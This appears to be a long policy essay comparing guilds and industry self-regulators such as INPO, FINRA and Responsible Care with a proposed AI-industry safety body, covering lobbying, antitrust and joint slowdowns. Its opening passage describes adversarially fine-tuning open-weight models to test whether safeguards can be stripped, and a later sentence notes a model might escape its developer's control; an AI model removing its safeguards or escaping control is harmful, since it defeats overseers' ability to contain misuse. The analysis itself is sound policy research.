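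A standard could require a result instead of a method. Developers would have to show that an expert with a realistic budget cannot modify the model so that it gives a novice serious help in causing harm. Developers of open-weight models can run such a test. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the result still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues instead removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data. The model still did poorly on the subject after 10,000 further training steps meant to teach it. But it could use dangerous information that a user pasted into a question, so filtering is only a partial safeguard.

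Some open-weight models would fail, most likely the most capable ones, and there would be a real reason to exclude them. A fair standard would be equally strict about theft, since a thief can use a stolen model as freely as an open-weight one. The study of the 2023 commitments found that the leading companies disclosed very little about how they protect their weights. A standards body that required open-weight developers to be able to recall their models but was lenient about its members' own security would be hard to defend on grounds of risk.

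### The dispute over SAFA's scope

Developers outside SAFA worry either that it will cover them and cost them money, or that it will leave them out while it writes rules that later apply to them. The reported plan to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round eases the first worry but reinforces the second. 李 reports industry fears that SAFA could become a new condition of entry and that open-weight developers in particular would struggle to take part in writing the standards.

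Leaving Meta out for now also looks odd beside the White House Accord, which Meta and xAI signed along with Google and OpenAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The signatories promised internal and external audits and oversight by their boards, and the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding. If it did, and regulators accepted only auditors with SAFA's qualification, Meta would have to hire from a list that three competitors had drawn up without it. Public reports mention no such proposal, but regulators could favor those competitors without intending to, as the American states that adopted the boiler code did with McDonnell & Miller.

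In SAFA's favour, testing everyone from the start would be more expensive for small developers and slower to set up, and three companies can agree on a method sooner than thirty. The simplest solution is to separate the duty to be tested from the right to take part. A company whose models are too weak to need an assessment could still comment on the benchmarks, vote on them and appeal against decisions. ANSI already has a similar rule for American safety standards. No single interest group may normally hold more than a third of the seats on the committee that approves a standard, so a committee of only three frontier labs would break the rule.

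Researchers will be able to test most of these claims within a few years. If the thresholds are burdensome, developers will keep their models just below them. French firms bunch at 49 employees because many labour rules begin at 50, and a cluster of models trained with slightly under 10²⁶ operations would similarly suggest that developers are avoiding the rules. Companies that never started are harder to find, but investors could say which projects they turned down and whether the cost of compliance was a reason.

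To test for design barriers, an independent laboratory could strip the safeguards from open and closed models of similar ability and measure how much dangerous help each then gives. A standard that passes the closed model but fails an equally harmless open one protects a business model. SAFA could answer many of the remaining questions by publishing who applied to join, whom it refused and why, who employs the people who write its benchmarks, and what it charges non-members for the assessment its members get.

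## Lobbying: what governments and producers give each other

A guild could keep a stranger out of its trade only if a court was willing to punish him, so the masters had to win over whoever ran the courts. AI companies need governments too. A government can turn their standards into law, set aside state laws they dislike, or promise not to prosecute them for cooperating with each other. What the companies give in return affects whom the rules benefit.

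### The guild bargain

Ogilvie's *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (2020) draws on 732 observations of what guilds offered rulers and town councils in 16 European economies between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. Guilds paid cash for their privileges and handed over part of their revenues. They also lent money at low interest, helped collect taxes, contributed to wars and gave political support.

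The loans and the help with taxes suited rulers particularly well. A prince who had to pay his army in spring couldn't wait for the autumn taxes, but a guild could lend him the money and collect it from its members later. Masters also knew which workshops were busy, information that tax officials often lacked. Haggling over a charter was useful too, because a guild's offer gave the ruler some idea of how profitable the trade was.

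Guilds spent heavily to keep their privileges. In a sample of 43 guilds from seven economies, the average guild spent the equivalent of 1,759 days of a master's wages on lobbying every year. Spending probably varied widely, since one German weavers' guild spent only 115 days' earnings a year on lobbying and outside disputes together. In a guild of 100 masters who each worked 280 days a year, 1,759 days would cost each member about 6% of his income. Higher prices could easily cover that. Where Ogilvie could compare guild prices with others, guild prices were 47% higher on average. But people were most likely to write prices down when they were complaining about them, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

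Some of the money only cancelled out other lobbying. If the joiners spend 500 days' wages to win the right to make coffins and the carpenters spend 500 to stop them, one side gets the work but the number of coffins stays the same. Lawyers profited from such disputes. Turgot, the French finance minister who tried to abolish the guilds in 1776, told the king that guild disputes were a rich source of profit for "the people of the Palace", meaning the law courts.

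One defence of merchant guilds is that they helped rulers make believable promises of safety to foreign traders. Dessí and Ogilvie question this defence in *Social Capital and Collusion*, using a model in which rulers and merchant guilds collude.

### Where the bargain broke down

Governments in England and the Low Countries gradually stopped enforcing guild privileges after about 1500. The English crown dissolved the religious guilds during the Reformation, confiscated the religious property of the craft guilds, and became reluctant to charter new guilds outside London. Only a quarter of the English guilds of 1500 survived to 1600. Amsterdam barred merchant guilds altogether, and Leiden, the greatest Dutch textile city, abolished its craft guilds.

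Ogilvie explains the change mainly by rulers' access to other sources of money. Parliaments limited the crown's power to sell privileges for revenue. Governments also learned to tax everybody and to borrow on public markets, so a guild's loan mattered less. Towns competed with each other, which made it harder for any one of them to obtain a monopoly, and there were enough rich people outside the guilds to object. She adds that historians still argue about the reasons. The change was also uneven, since Dutch guild rules tightened again after about 1670.

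In most German lands, Austria, Spain and Scandinavia, rulers kept profiting from the bargain. When industry moved to the countryside, the town guilds asked for protection against their rural competitors, and rulers granted it in exchange for a share of the proceeds. New guilds were still forming in the eighteenth century. Many of these states abolished guilds only in the 1860s or later, usually after a bitter political fight.

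The best evidence that guilds' political power did harm comes from comparing towns. Ogilvie cites the political scientist David Stasavage's work on 85 cities between 1000 and 1800. Population growth slowed after guilds rebelled and won seats on the town council, but did not change where their revolts failed. This comparison is better than one between England and Austria, because both groups of towns had discontented guilds. Even so, revolts may have succeeded mostly where the ruling merchants were already in decline, and that decline could have slowed growth by itself.

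### A voice for ordinary townspeople

A guild's seat on the council can also be seen as progress. Maarten Prak, lead author on the guild register study, defends this view in *Citizens without Nations* (Prak 2020), a reply to critics of his book of that name. He argues that long before modern democracy, townspeople took an active part in running their towns through guilds, civic militias and similar bodies. The French Revolution destroyed these bodies, and by his account it took most of a century to build anything that let ordinary people challenge the authorities as effectively.

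Prak admits that his picture may be too rosy, and that town citizenship shut many people out. Ogilvie accepts that craft guilds in some towns broke the hold of merchants and old families on the council. She objects that guild masters, who made up about 36% of household heads and 8% of inhabitants across 47 towns, then used their seats against everyone else. A master cap-maker on the council had a strong reason to stop a widow from sewing caps for sale, while a nobleman had little reason to care.

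Guilds could also defend their members against more powerful people. In 1650 the ruler of Württemberg gave a company of merchants the sole right to finish and export the region's worsteds, so each weaver had to deal with a monopoly. A weavers' guild could at least bargain with the company, and part of whatever the guild won came from the merchants rather than from customers.

This defence works only if the members are weak to begin with, so it doesn't help SAFA much. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have no trouble getting a minister to listen. The small developers who might need a guild to speak for them are outside the group.

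### What abolition under French rule can show

The best test of what guilds did would be to abolish them in some places and not in others, and French armies came close to doing this. France ended its own guilds in 1791 and extended the reform to the German territories it occupied, which it chose for military and ideological reasons rather than for their economic promise.

*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) compares 19 German territories, eight of which France had controlled for between three and 19 years. It measures prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the Elbe, that share was 11.8% in the occupied territories and 8.5% in the others in 1800, and 43.6% and 35.6% in 1900. The main estimate implies that 19 years of French rule added about 12 percentage points to the share by 1900. The evidence is thin, because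 the main comparison covers only 13 territories. The effect there is borderline significant, and it loses statistical significance when each territory counts equally instead of by population.

Even if the effect is real, it is unknown how much of it came from abolishing guilds, because the French made other reforms around the same time. In the Rhineland they abolished guilds in 1795 and serfdom in 1798, introduced a civil code in 1802 and began to free land from feudal dues in 1804. Acemoglu and colleagues averaged the number of years each of the four reforms had been in force to make a single index. The index therefore can't separate growth caused by abolishing guilds from growth caused by, for example, merchants being able to enforce contracts in decent courts.

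Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, also dispute the dates. They corrected 31 of 57 and dropped serfdom, which had died out before the French arrived. These changes make the index look quite different.

| Territories | Reform index in 1850, Acemoglu and colleagues | Reform index in 1850, Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| Under French control | 32.4 | 32.8 |
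| Never under French control, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Never under French control, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

On the corrected dates, the occupied territories had little head start, and Kopsidis and Bromley attribute German growth largely to coal. The two sides also disagree by decades about when some territories abolished their guilds. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues date abolition in Baden to 1862, while Kopsidis and Bromley date it to 1810. Part of the dispute may be over whether a guild that had lost most of its powers counts as abolished.

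Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, re-examined county data from Prussia, which included the Rhineland after 1815. The French had mostly occupied the west, which was already richer than the east. Once he allowed for such regional differences, he found no benefit from French rule. Prussia had also ended guild restrictions on its own in 1810, and some rulers who returned after 1815 restored their guilds for 20 or 30 years.

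So the French episode does little to settle the debate between Epstein and Ogilvie. Places that loosened guild rules and changed little else are more informative. In Brno, for example, the woollen industry grew rapidly after the weavers' guilds lost control of entry and technology in the 1760s. But historians are more likely to write about towns that boomed after such changes than about towns where nothing happened.

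### What Europe gave the companies

The EU's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to a joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The law presumes that a company following an officially adopted standard complies with the matching rules, which gives companies a reason to join the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in January 2025. Companies and consultancies supplied 55% of them and civil society 9%, and Microsoft and IBM had four members each. The members draft the standards, but national standards bodies cast the formal votes. The committee mostly deals with AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, while frontier models come under the Code of Practice.

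The committee drafting the standards ran late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on many sensitive uses by up to 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready. Nobody has shown that company members deliberately slowed the work. But when a law depends on a standard, slow drafting delays the law, so members who would gain from a delay can bring it about by doing nothing.

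Campaigners made a similar complaint about the Code of Practice. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants typed questions into an online tool during large meetings. The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to a list of optional ones, and members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. But the companies got only part of what they wanted. The final text kept a duty of outside evaluation that some providers had attacked in public, and Meta refused to sign.

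The US government also lobbied on their behalf. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. Rulers also protected guilds, as when Venice blocked imports of French mirrors to shield the glassblowers of Murano from competition.

### What Washington wants and what it offers

Much of the bargaining in the United States has been about state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies voluntarily share models and knowledge with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI bills, of which it had counted 781 that year. The terms are close to those of a guild, which gave a higher authority information and cooperation in return for protection. That August OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with CAISI, the federal testing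 centre.

Anthropic took the other side. When the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, although he thought a federal transparency standard could later replace the state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

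A patchwork of state laws is itself a barrier to entry, because fifty sets of paperwork cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. That is a reasonable argument for one national rule, but Dutch and English history suggests that such a rule also carries a risk. Guilds found monopolies harder to obtain where towns competed and no single authority could grant one everywhere. If Congress set aside state laws in favour of a standard the industry had drafted, the companies would have to persuade only one government, and their critics could no longer turn to the states.

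Both sides have spent money to promote their positions. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Larger sums have gone into elections. The table shows these sums as of February 2026, well before the midterms.

| Political group | Main backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI, personally | $125 million raised in 2025 | One light national rulebook |
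| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | Safety rules, and no override of state laws without them |
| Meta's own committees | Meta | $65 million planned | State politicians friendly to the industry |

Anthropic and a founder of OpenAI are backing rival campaigns, although the two companies are partners in SAFA. This is evidence against a simple cartel in which incumbents all seek the same privilege, at least in state law. It doesn't show that the public is well represented, because both funders come from the industry.

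In the clearest case of companies paying for permission, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. Guilds similarly gave their rulers a share of their revenues, though the export licences did not exclude other companies.

For frontier models, the government mainly wants early access and technical help. The executive order of June 2026 asked developers to show the government new models before release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that officials were negotiating benchmarks and timelines for releases, and rules on who could use the models at home and abroad. An earlier draft of the order had a much longer review period.

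Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, sees a pattern in which plans for binding review become voluntary after the industry contacts the government. The latest example is Mark Zuckerberg's call to the president. Politico reported that Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national AI regulator in the week of 17 August. By early September, the two remaining options were a FINRA-style body funded by the companies and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one American film studios run. Accounts of the call differ. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea, while in another account he asked only for sympathetic appointees.

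The call may not have caused the weaker plan that followed it. Officials had been fighting for months over which of them would control AI policy, and that alone could have stalled a strict rule. Hassabis's FINRA-style plan, proposed a month before the call, already relied on industry funding. The White House's reported instruction to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first is more revealing. It gave the three companies a head start in writing the rules and spared the government a decision. It did not give them a court that would enforce those rules against outsiders, which was a guild's most valuable possession.

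### Where antitrust law draws the line

The instruction gave them no legal protection either. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an official's informal approval is no defence. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about their scheme to keep petrol prices high. The Court replied that the companies would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme.

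Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output almost automatically, regardless of the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applied this distinction to four ways in which labs might pause work on a dangerous model.

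| Kind of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| By contract | Labs promise each other to stop if any model fails a test | High, because it looks like a limit on output |
| Through a shared auditor | Each lab promises the auditor to stop if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
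| By law | A regulator orders the pause | None |

OpenAI's charter shows how little rivals can do together without legal risk. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded rival that gets close to human-level AI first. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would require the rival's consent, and stopping and assisting together might be an illegal agreement.

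The shared auditor is the version closest to SAFA, but it lets one company's failed test stop another company's work, much as an agreement on output would. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests another route, a professional body like the American Medical Association, with an ethical code that would forbid members from building unsafe AI. The paper calls the case for the gentler test only arguable.

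A 2004 law guarantees that organisations that write technical standards are judged under the rule of reason in antitrust cases, but only if they are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The law doesn't protect the companies taking part. A group of three frontier labs would have trouble meeting those conditions. Changing SAFA to meet them would make it fairer to Cohere and reduce its legal risk.

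A government can give fuller protection if it takes responsibility for the rules. The leading case on how much responsibility it must take concerns North Carolina's state dental board, where six of the eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When salons and kiosks began whitening teeth for less, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering whiteners to stop, many warning the recipients that they were committing a crime, and the whiteners left the market. The board claimed the states' immunity from federal antitrust law.

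In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the board's claim to antitrust immunity by six votes to three. If people who work in a trade control its board, the board has immunity only when the state actively supervises it, and the mere possibility of supervision isn't enough. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must be able to veto or change it, and must not work in the trade.

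The rule governs state boards, so it would not apply directly to a federal body like Google's FARO, whose protection would depend on the law that created it. Two Supreme Court cases on stock exchanges show what to expect. In 1963 the Court held the New York Stock Exchange liable for making its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. No agency had the power to review the order. In 1975 the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune because the SEC had the power to supervise them and had used it. The "ultimate veto" in Google's proposal would give FARO little protection if the agency holding it never read the rules, and SAFA has no such protection because it has no agency above it.

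### The subscribers' lawsuit and the waiver

The subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026 argue that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. But rivals can legally say similar things, or even do similar things, unless they agreed to, and since 2007 a plaintiff has had to offer facts that make an agreement plausible before the case can go ahead. The plaintiffs can point out that three of the four companies were planning SAFA together at the time, though a plan to test models does not commit the companies to building fewer of them.

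The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work need not wait for one. The administration dismissed the request as an attempt to shut out competitors. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents business, so it is unlikely to have picked a panel hostile to the companies.

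Both approaches have precedents in computer security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A year later Congress wrote a specific antitrust exemption for such sharing. Guidance is quicker than an exemption, easier to withdraw and less likely to cover something nobody intended. The agencies currently offer less of it, since in 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

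Guidance only tells companies what the federal agencies will do, though, and customers and state attorneys general can also sue. Official reassurance would not have stopped the subscribers from suing in September. Amodei therefore has a point, at least about agreements that courts would condemn without hearing the reasons for them. Guidance is probably enough for sharing test methods or accident reports, because the rule of reason should apply and the benefits are easy to explain.

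### Is a joint slowdown like a guild's limit on output?

Guilds limited looms, workers and working hours, and Ogilvie estimates that a successful guild could hold output to between a third and two-thirds of what was technically possible. An agreement among AI labs to train fewer models, or delay training them, would also limit output and could be just as profitable.

Suppose two labs each plan to spend $5 billion on a new model. If both go ahead, they mostly win customers from each other, and neither earns much more. If both agree to skip the model, each keeps its customers and saves $5 billion. The labs benefit from this agreement, and customers lose a better product, whether the model is dangerous or safe. A lab's willingness to slow down alongside its competitors is therefore weak evidence that it sees a danger. Willingness to slow down alone is stronger evidence, because the lab risks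 losing customers.

The purpose can still be different. Extra cloth from a busy weaver hurt only other weavers, but a more capable model might help a stranger make a weapon, or escape its developer's control. An American court can hardly take this into account. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' professional society's rule against competing on price, which was supposedly needed because low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court refused to hear the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and said that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing antitrust law. The refusal makes sense, because almost any trade could make the same argument about its own product. It also means that the labs can't decide for themselves that a slowdown is justified. In practice, Congress or an agency acting under a statute has to decide.

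Readers could tell a good deal about an agreement's purpose from its terms. A safety pause would begin when an outside tester found a specific danger and end when the tester was satisfied with the fix. It would leave the labs free to cut prices and sell their existing models. A cartel would want the pause to start and end on set dates and to cover harmless models as well.

Members should also be free to do better than the standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology. The agreement limited how much the carmakers cleaned their exhaust, though on paper it could look like a common environmental standard. A similar limit on safety spending would suit AI labs just as well.

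Researchers could settle some of this with existing documents. The drafts of the EU Code are public, so researchers could trace how each commitment changed and, if the AI Office released the comments and workshop minutes, match the changes to them. If the changes followed the providers' objections even where the independent chairs had answered them, that would suggest a guild-like bargain. In Washington, the drafts of the executive orders and a dated list of calls and meetings would show whether the plans weakened before or after the companies contacted officials.

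If the labs ever paused development together, economists could check whether the price of existing models kept falling at its earlier rate, and whether the pause ended when outside testers cleared the models. If prices stopped falling, or the pause continued after the models were cleared, the labs would have restricted supply, as the Wildberg weavers did with their output quotas.

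## What separates industry-run safety bodies that worked from those that did not

Since the 1930s, several American industries have set up bodies to police their own safety or honesty. For some of these bodies, researchers have figures of a kind that no guild left behind. The bodies' results range from apparently excellent to nil, so comparing them gives some idea of why some worked and others did not.

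### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They pay for it and supply its directors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* listed a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member companies. INPO has about 300 staff and borrows some 60 more from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

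An INPO team, which includes people who run other companies' plants, visits a station, compares it with good practice elsewhere, and writes down each weakness and its causes. It also examines things government inspectors tend to leave alone, such as how the parent company manages the station. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

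The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies largely on embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers. It can't fine anybody and keeps its reports confidential. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that chief executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with badly run stations must answer for them. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal units in Ohio.

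Insurers and the NRC put stronger pressure on plants. INPO's ratings affect a plant's insurance premiums and cover, according to slides published by CSIS. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, count two cases in which INPO showed its findings to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of them. The regulator also mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management in private for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and a harsh INPO report then helped push out the company's top executives.

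Reactor owners also have a financial interest in the safety of each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident costs more than the $500 million that the plant's own insurance covers, and each can now owe roughly $160 million per reactor. In 1979 the limit was only $5 million per reactor, so fear of the public and of a harsher regulator probably did more to prompt the industry's quick response that year. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power and despises its regulator, credits the response to the shared liability, which he calls a "suicide pact".

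American plants have improved. A typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s, against about 92% in later figures from James Ellis, a former head of INPO. A 1998 MIT modelling study cited by Camacho found that INPO's work reduced unexpected shutdowns, even when its purpose was safety. Fewer shutdowns also meant that much of INPO's advice paid for itself. INPO's Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from one simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

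It is much harder to say how much of the safety gain INPO caused. Every American company with a reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979. In the 1990s some states opened their electricity markets to competition, which rewarded owners for keeping plants running. Owners also closed some of the worst plants, which raised the average. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together.

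The lack of another meltdown is weak evidence of safety, just as a decade without a disaster would be for an AI developer. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If the true risk was one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of a clean record was about 64%. If the risk was ten times smaller, it was about 96%. The record makes a rate of one in 1,000 very unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish between the two lower rates. There have also been near misses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

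Ellis himself called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient". After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling still studied INPO as a model for offshore oil. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, the commission presented self-policing as a supplement to government enforcement. In its report, it also warned against leaving safety standards to the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. In 2011 the industry set up its new safety centre inside the Petroleum Institute.

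INPO now has trouble recruiting newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit without knowing what the NRC would require. Nieh has justified plans for fewer NRC inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC does less because INPO exists, companies will face less of the pressure that made them listen to INPO.

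### Chemicals

The chemical industry's trade association founded its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry, not just its worst companies. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices.

The codes set no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent the grades to the association. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

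King and Lenox could check the results because American plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

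Responsible Care attracted companies that released more toxic chemicals than others of their size and type. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record. The safest reading is that members improved no faster than non-members, although the chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. Non-members began improving faster after 1990 and members did not, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

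Members may have reported their releases more honestly than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The study also measured only routine pollution, while the codes covered accidents and workers' safety too. But members had chosen to be judged on their environmental record, and pollution was a large part of it.

King and Lenox attribute the failure to what the members were protecting. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch protect the fish they all live on. Chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing what people think instead of what companies do. Lenox adds that each member is tempted to let the others pay for the improvement. A common badge also helps careless companies by making all members look alike. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry later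 responded that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The study's figures end before those changes.

### Finance

FINRA, which polices American brokers, has the powers that Responsible Care lacked. It can fine its members, suspend them or bar them from the industry for life. According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's fees give it a budget of about $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval first.

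Outsiders hold most of the seats on FINRA's board, partly because the industry once failed to police itself. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor had not stopped this. The SEC then required more directors from outside the industry.

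*The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (Tuch, 2015) examines how FINRA disciplined its most powerful members. Investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and share sales, must register with FINRA and obey its rules. Tuch, a law professor, reviewed FINRA's disciplinary reports from January 2008 to June 2013 and read about 500 cases in detail to find those involving bankers.

| | Total FINRA sanctioned | For investment banking matters | For misconduct towards banking clients |
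|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 4,116 | 18 | 10 |
| Firms | 1,645 | 16 | 2 |

FINRA punished nobody for advice on a merger of public companies or a registered share offering, which are the bankers' most important work. In the same years, a Delaware court criticised bankers by name or by firm in its opinions. In one case, a bank secretly arranged a bid for its own client after the client had told it to stop looking for buyers. None of the criticised bankers had a disciplinary record. When FINRA did fine a banker, the fine was usually $5,000 to $20,000.

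Tuch could not calculate the bankers' chance of punishment, because FINRA doesn't say how many of its 630,000 registered people are bankers. They were probably punished less often than everyone else. At equal rates, the table's figures would imply only about 2,800 bankers, and there were almost certainly many more. The count doesn't measure how much misconduct FINRA missed, and FINRA gives priority to protecting ordinary investors, who need it more than large companies do. Morrison and Wilhelm (2015) called Tuch's conclusions "contestable".

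Tuch wanted to improve self-regulation rather than abolish it, because it can impose more detailed rules than courts can. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, had the opposite concern about FINRA, that a regulator with limited accountability controls an important part of the market. Both complaints can be true, since a self-regulator may be strict with small firms and timid with large ones. That is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI safety body whose members would all be large.

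### Licensing midwives and plumbers

Occupational licensing offers cleaner comparisons, because American states adopted different rules at different times. Around 1900 midwives attended roughly half of American births, and many mothers died of infections that clean hands could often have prevented. Between 1900 and 1940 many states and cities began to require midwives to be licensed. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and colleagues, 2020) compared deaths before and after these laws with deaths in places that had not changed their rules. Licensing cut maternal deaths by about 7%, and may have saved some infants as well. States that licensed midwives may also have been improving public health in other ways, and the comparison can only partly remove the effect of those improvements.

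Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and colleagues (2020) found no such benefit in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, a study of a large website where Americans hire plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. In trades and states with stricter licensing, customers had fewer workers to choose from and paid more, but they did not give better ratings or return to the site more often. The site displayed a worker's licence only after verifying it, so the researchers could also test whether displaying it won the worker more jobs. The display had little effect compared with reviews and prices. Ratings are an imperfect measure of safety, though, because customers can't see faulty wiring behind a new socket.

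The two studies fit the economics of information asymmetry, because a mother could not see the germs on a midwife's hands, while a homeowner can see a bad paint job and warn the next customer. Neither study tests whether producers should write the rules. State and city authorities made the midwife laws, often at the urging of doctors, who competed with midwives and welcomed having fewer of them, but the laws still saved lives.

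### Which conditions mattered

These cases suggest that a safety body works when somebody outside the industry can punish members, the inspectors don't depend on the people they inspect, outsiders can measure the harm, and members suffer from one another's failures.

| Case | Outside punishment | Independent inspectors | Measurable harm | Shared suffering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | NRC and insurers | Partly, since members run it | Shutdowns, but hardly accidents | Strong | Probably safer plants |
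| Responsible Care to 1996 | None | None | Yes, through federal reports | Through reputation | No faster improvement |
| FINRA and bankers | SEC | Partly, with a mostly outside board | Poorly | Weak | Very few cases |
| Midwife licensing | State or city | Public officials | Deaths | Weak | About 7% fewer maternal deaths |
| Home-services licensing | State | Varied by state, often boards of the trade | Only through ratings | Weak | Higher prices, same ratings |

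Five cases, each measured by a different result, can't prove a rule about four conditions, but they can rule out some simple answers. Responsible Care had measurable harm and a shared reputation but no punishment, and it failed. FINRA had the power to punish but rarely used it against bankers. Midwives had little stake in one another's reputations, so a shared reputation isn't necessary when a government makes and enforces the rule. It probably matters more when members must enforce the rules themselves. King and Lenox concluded that punishment should come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier.

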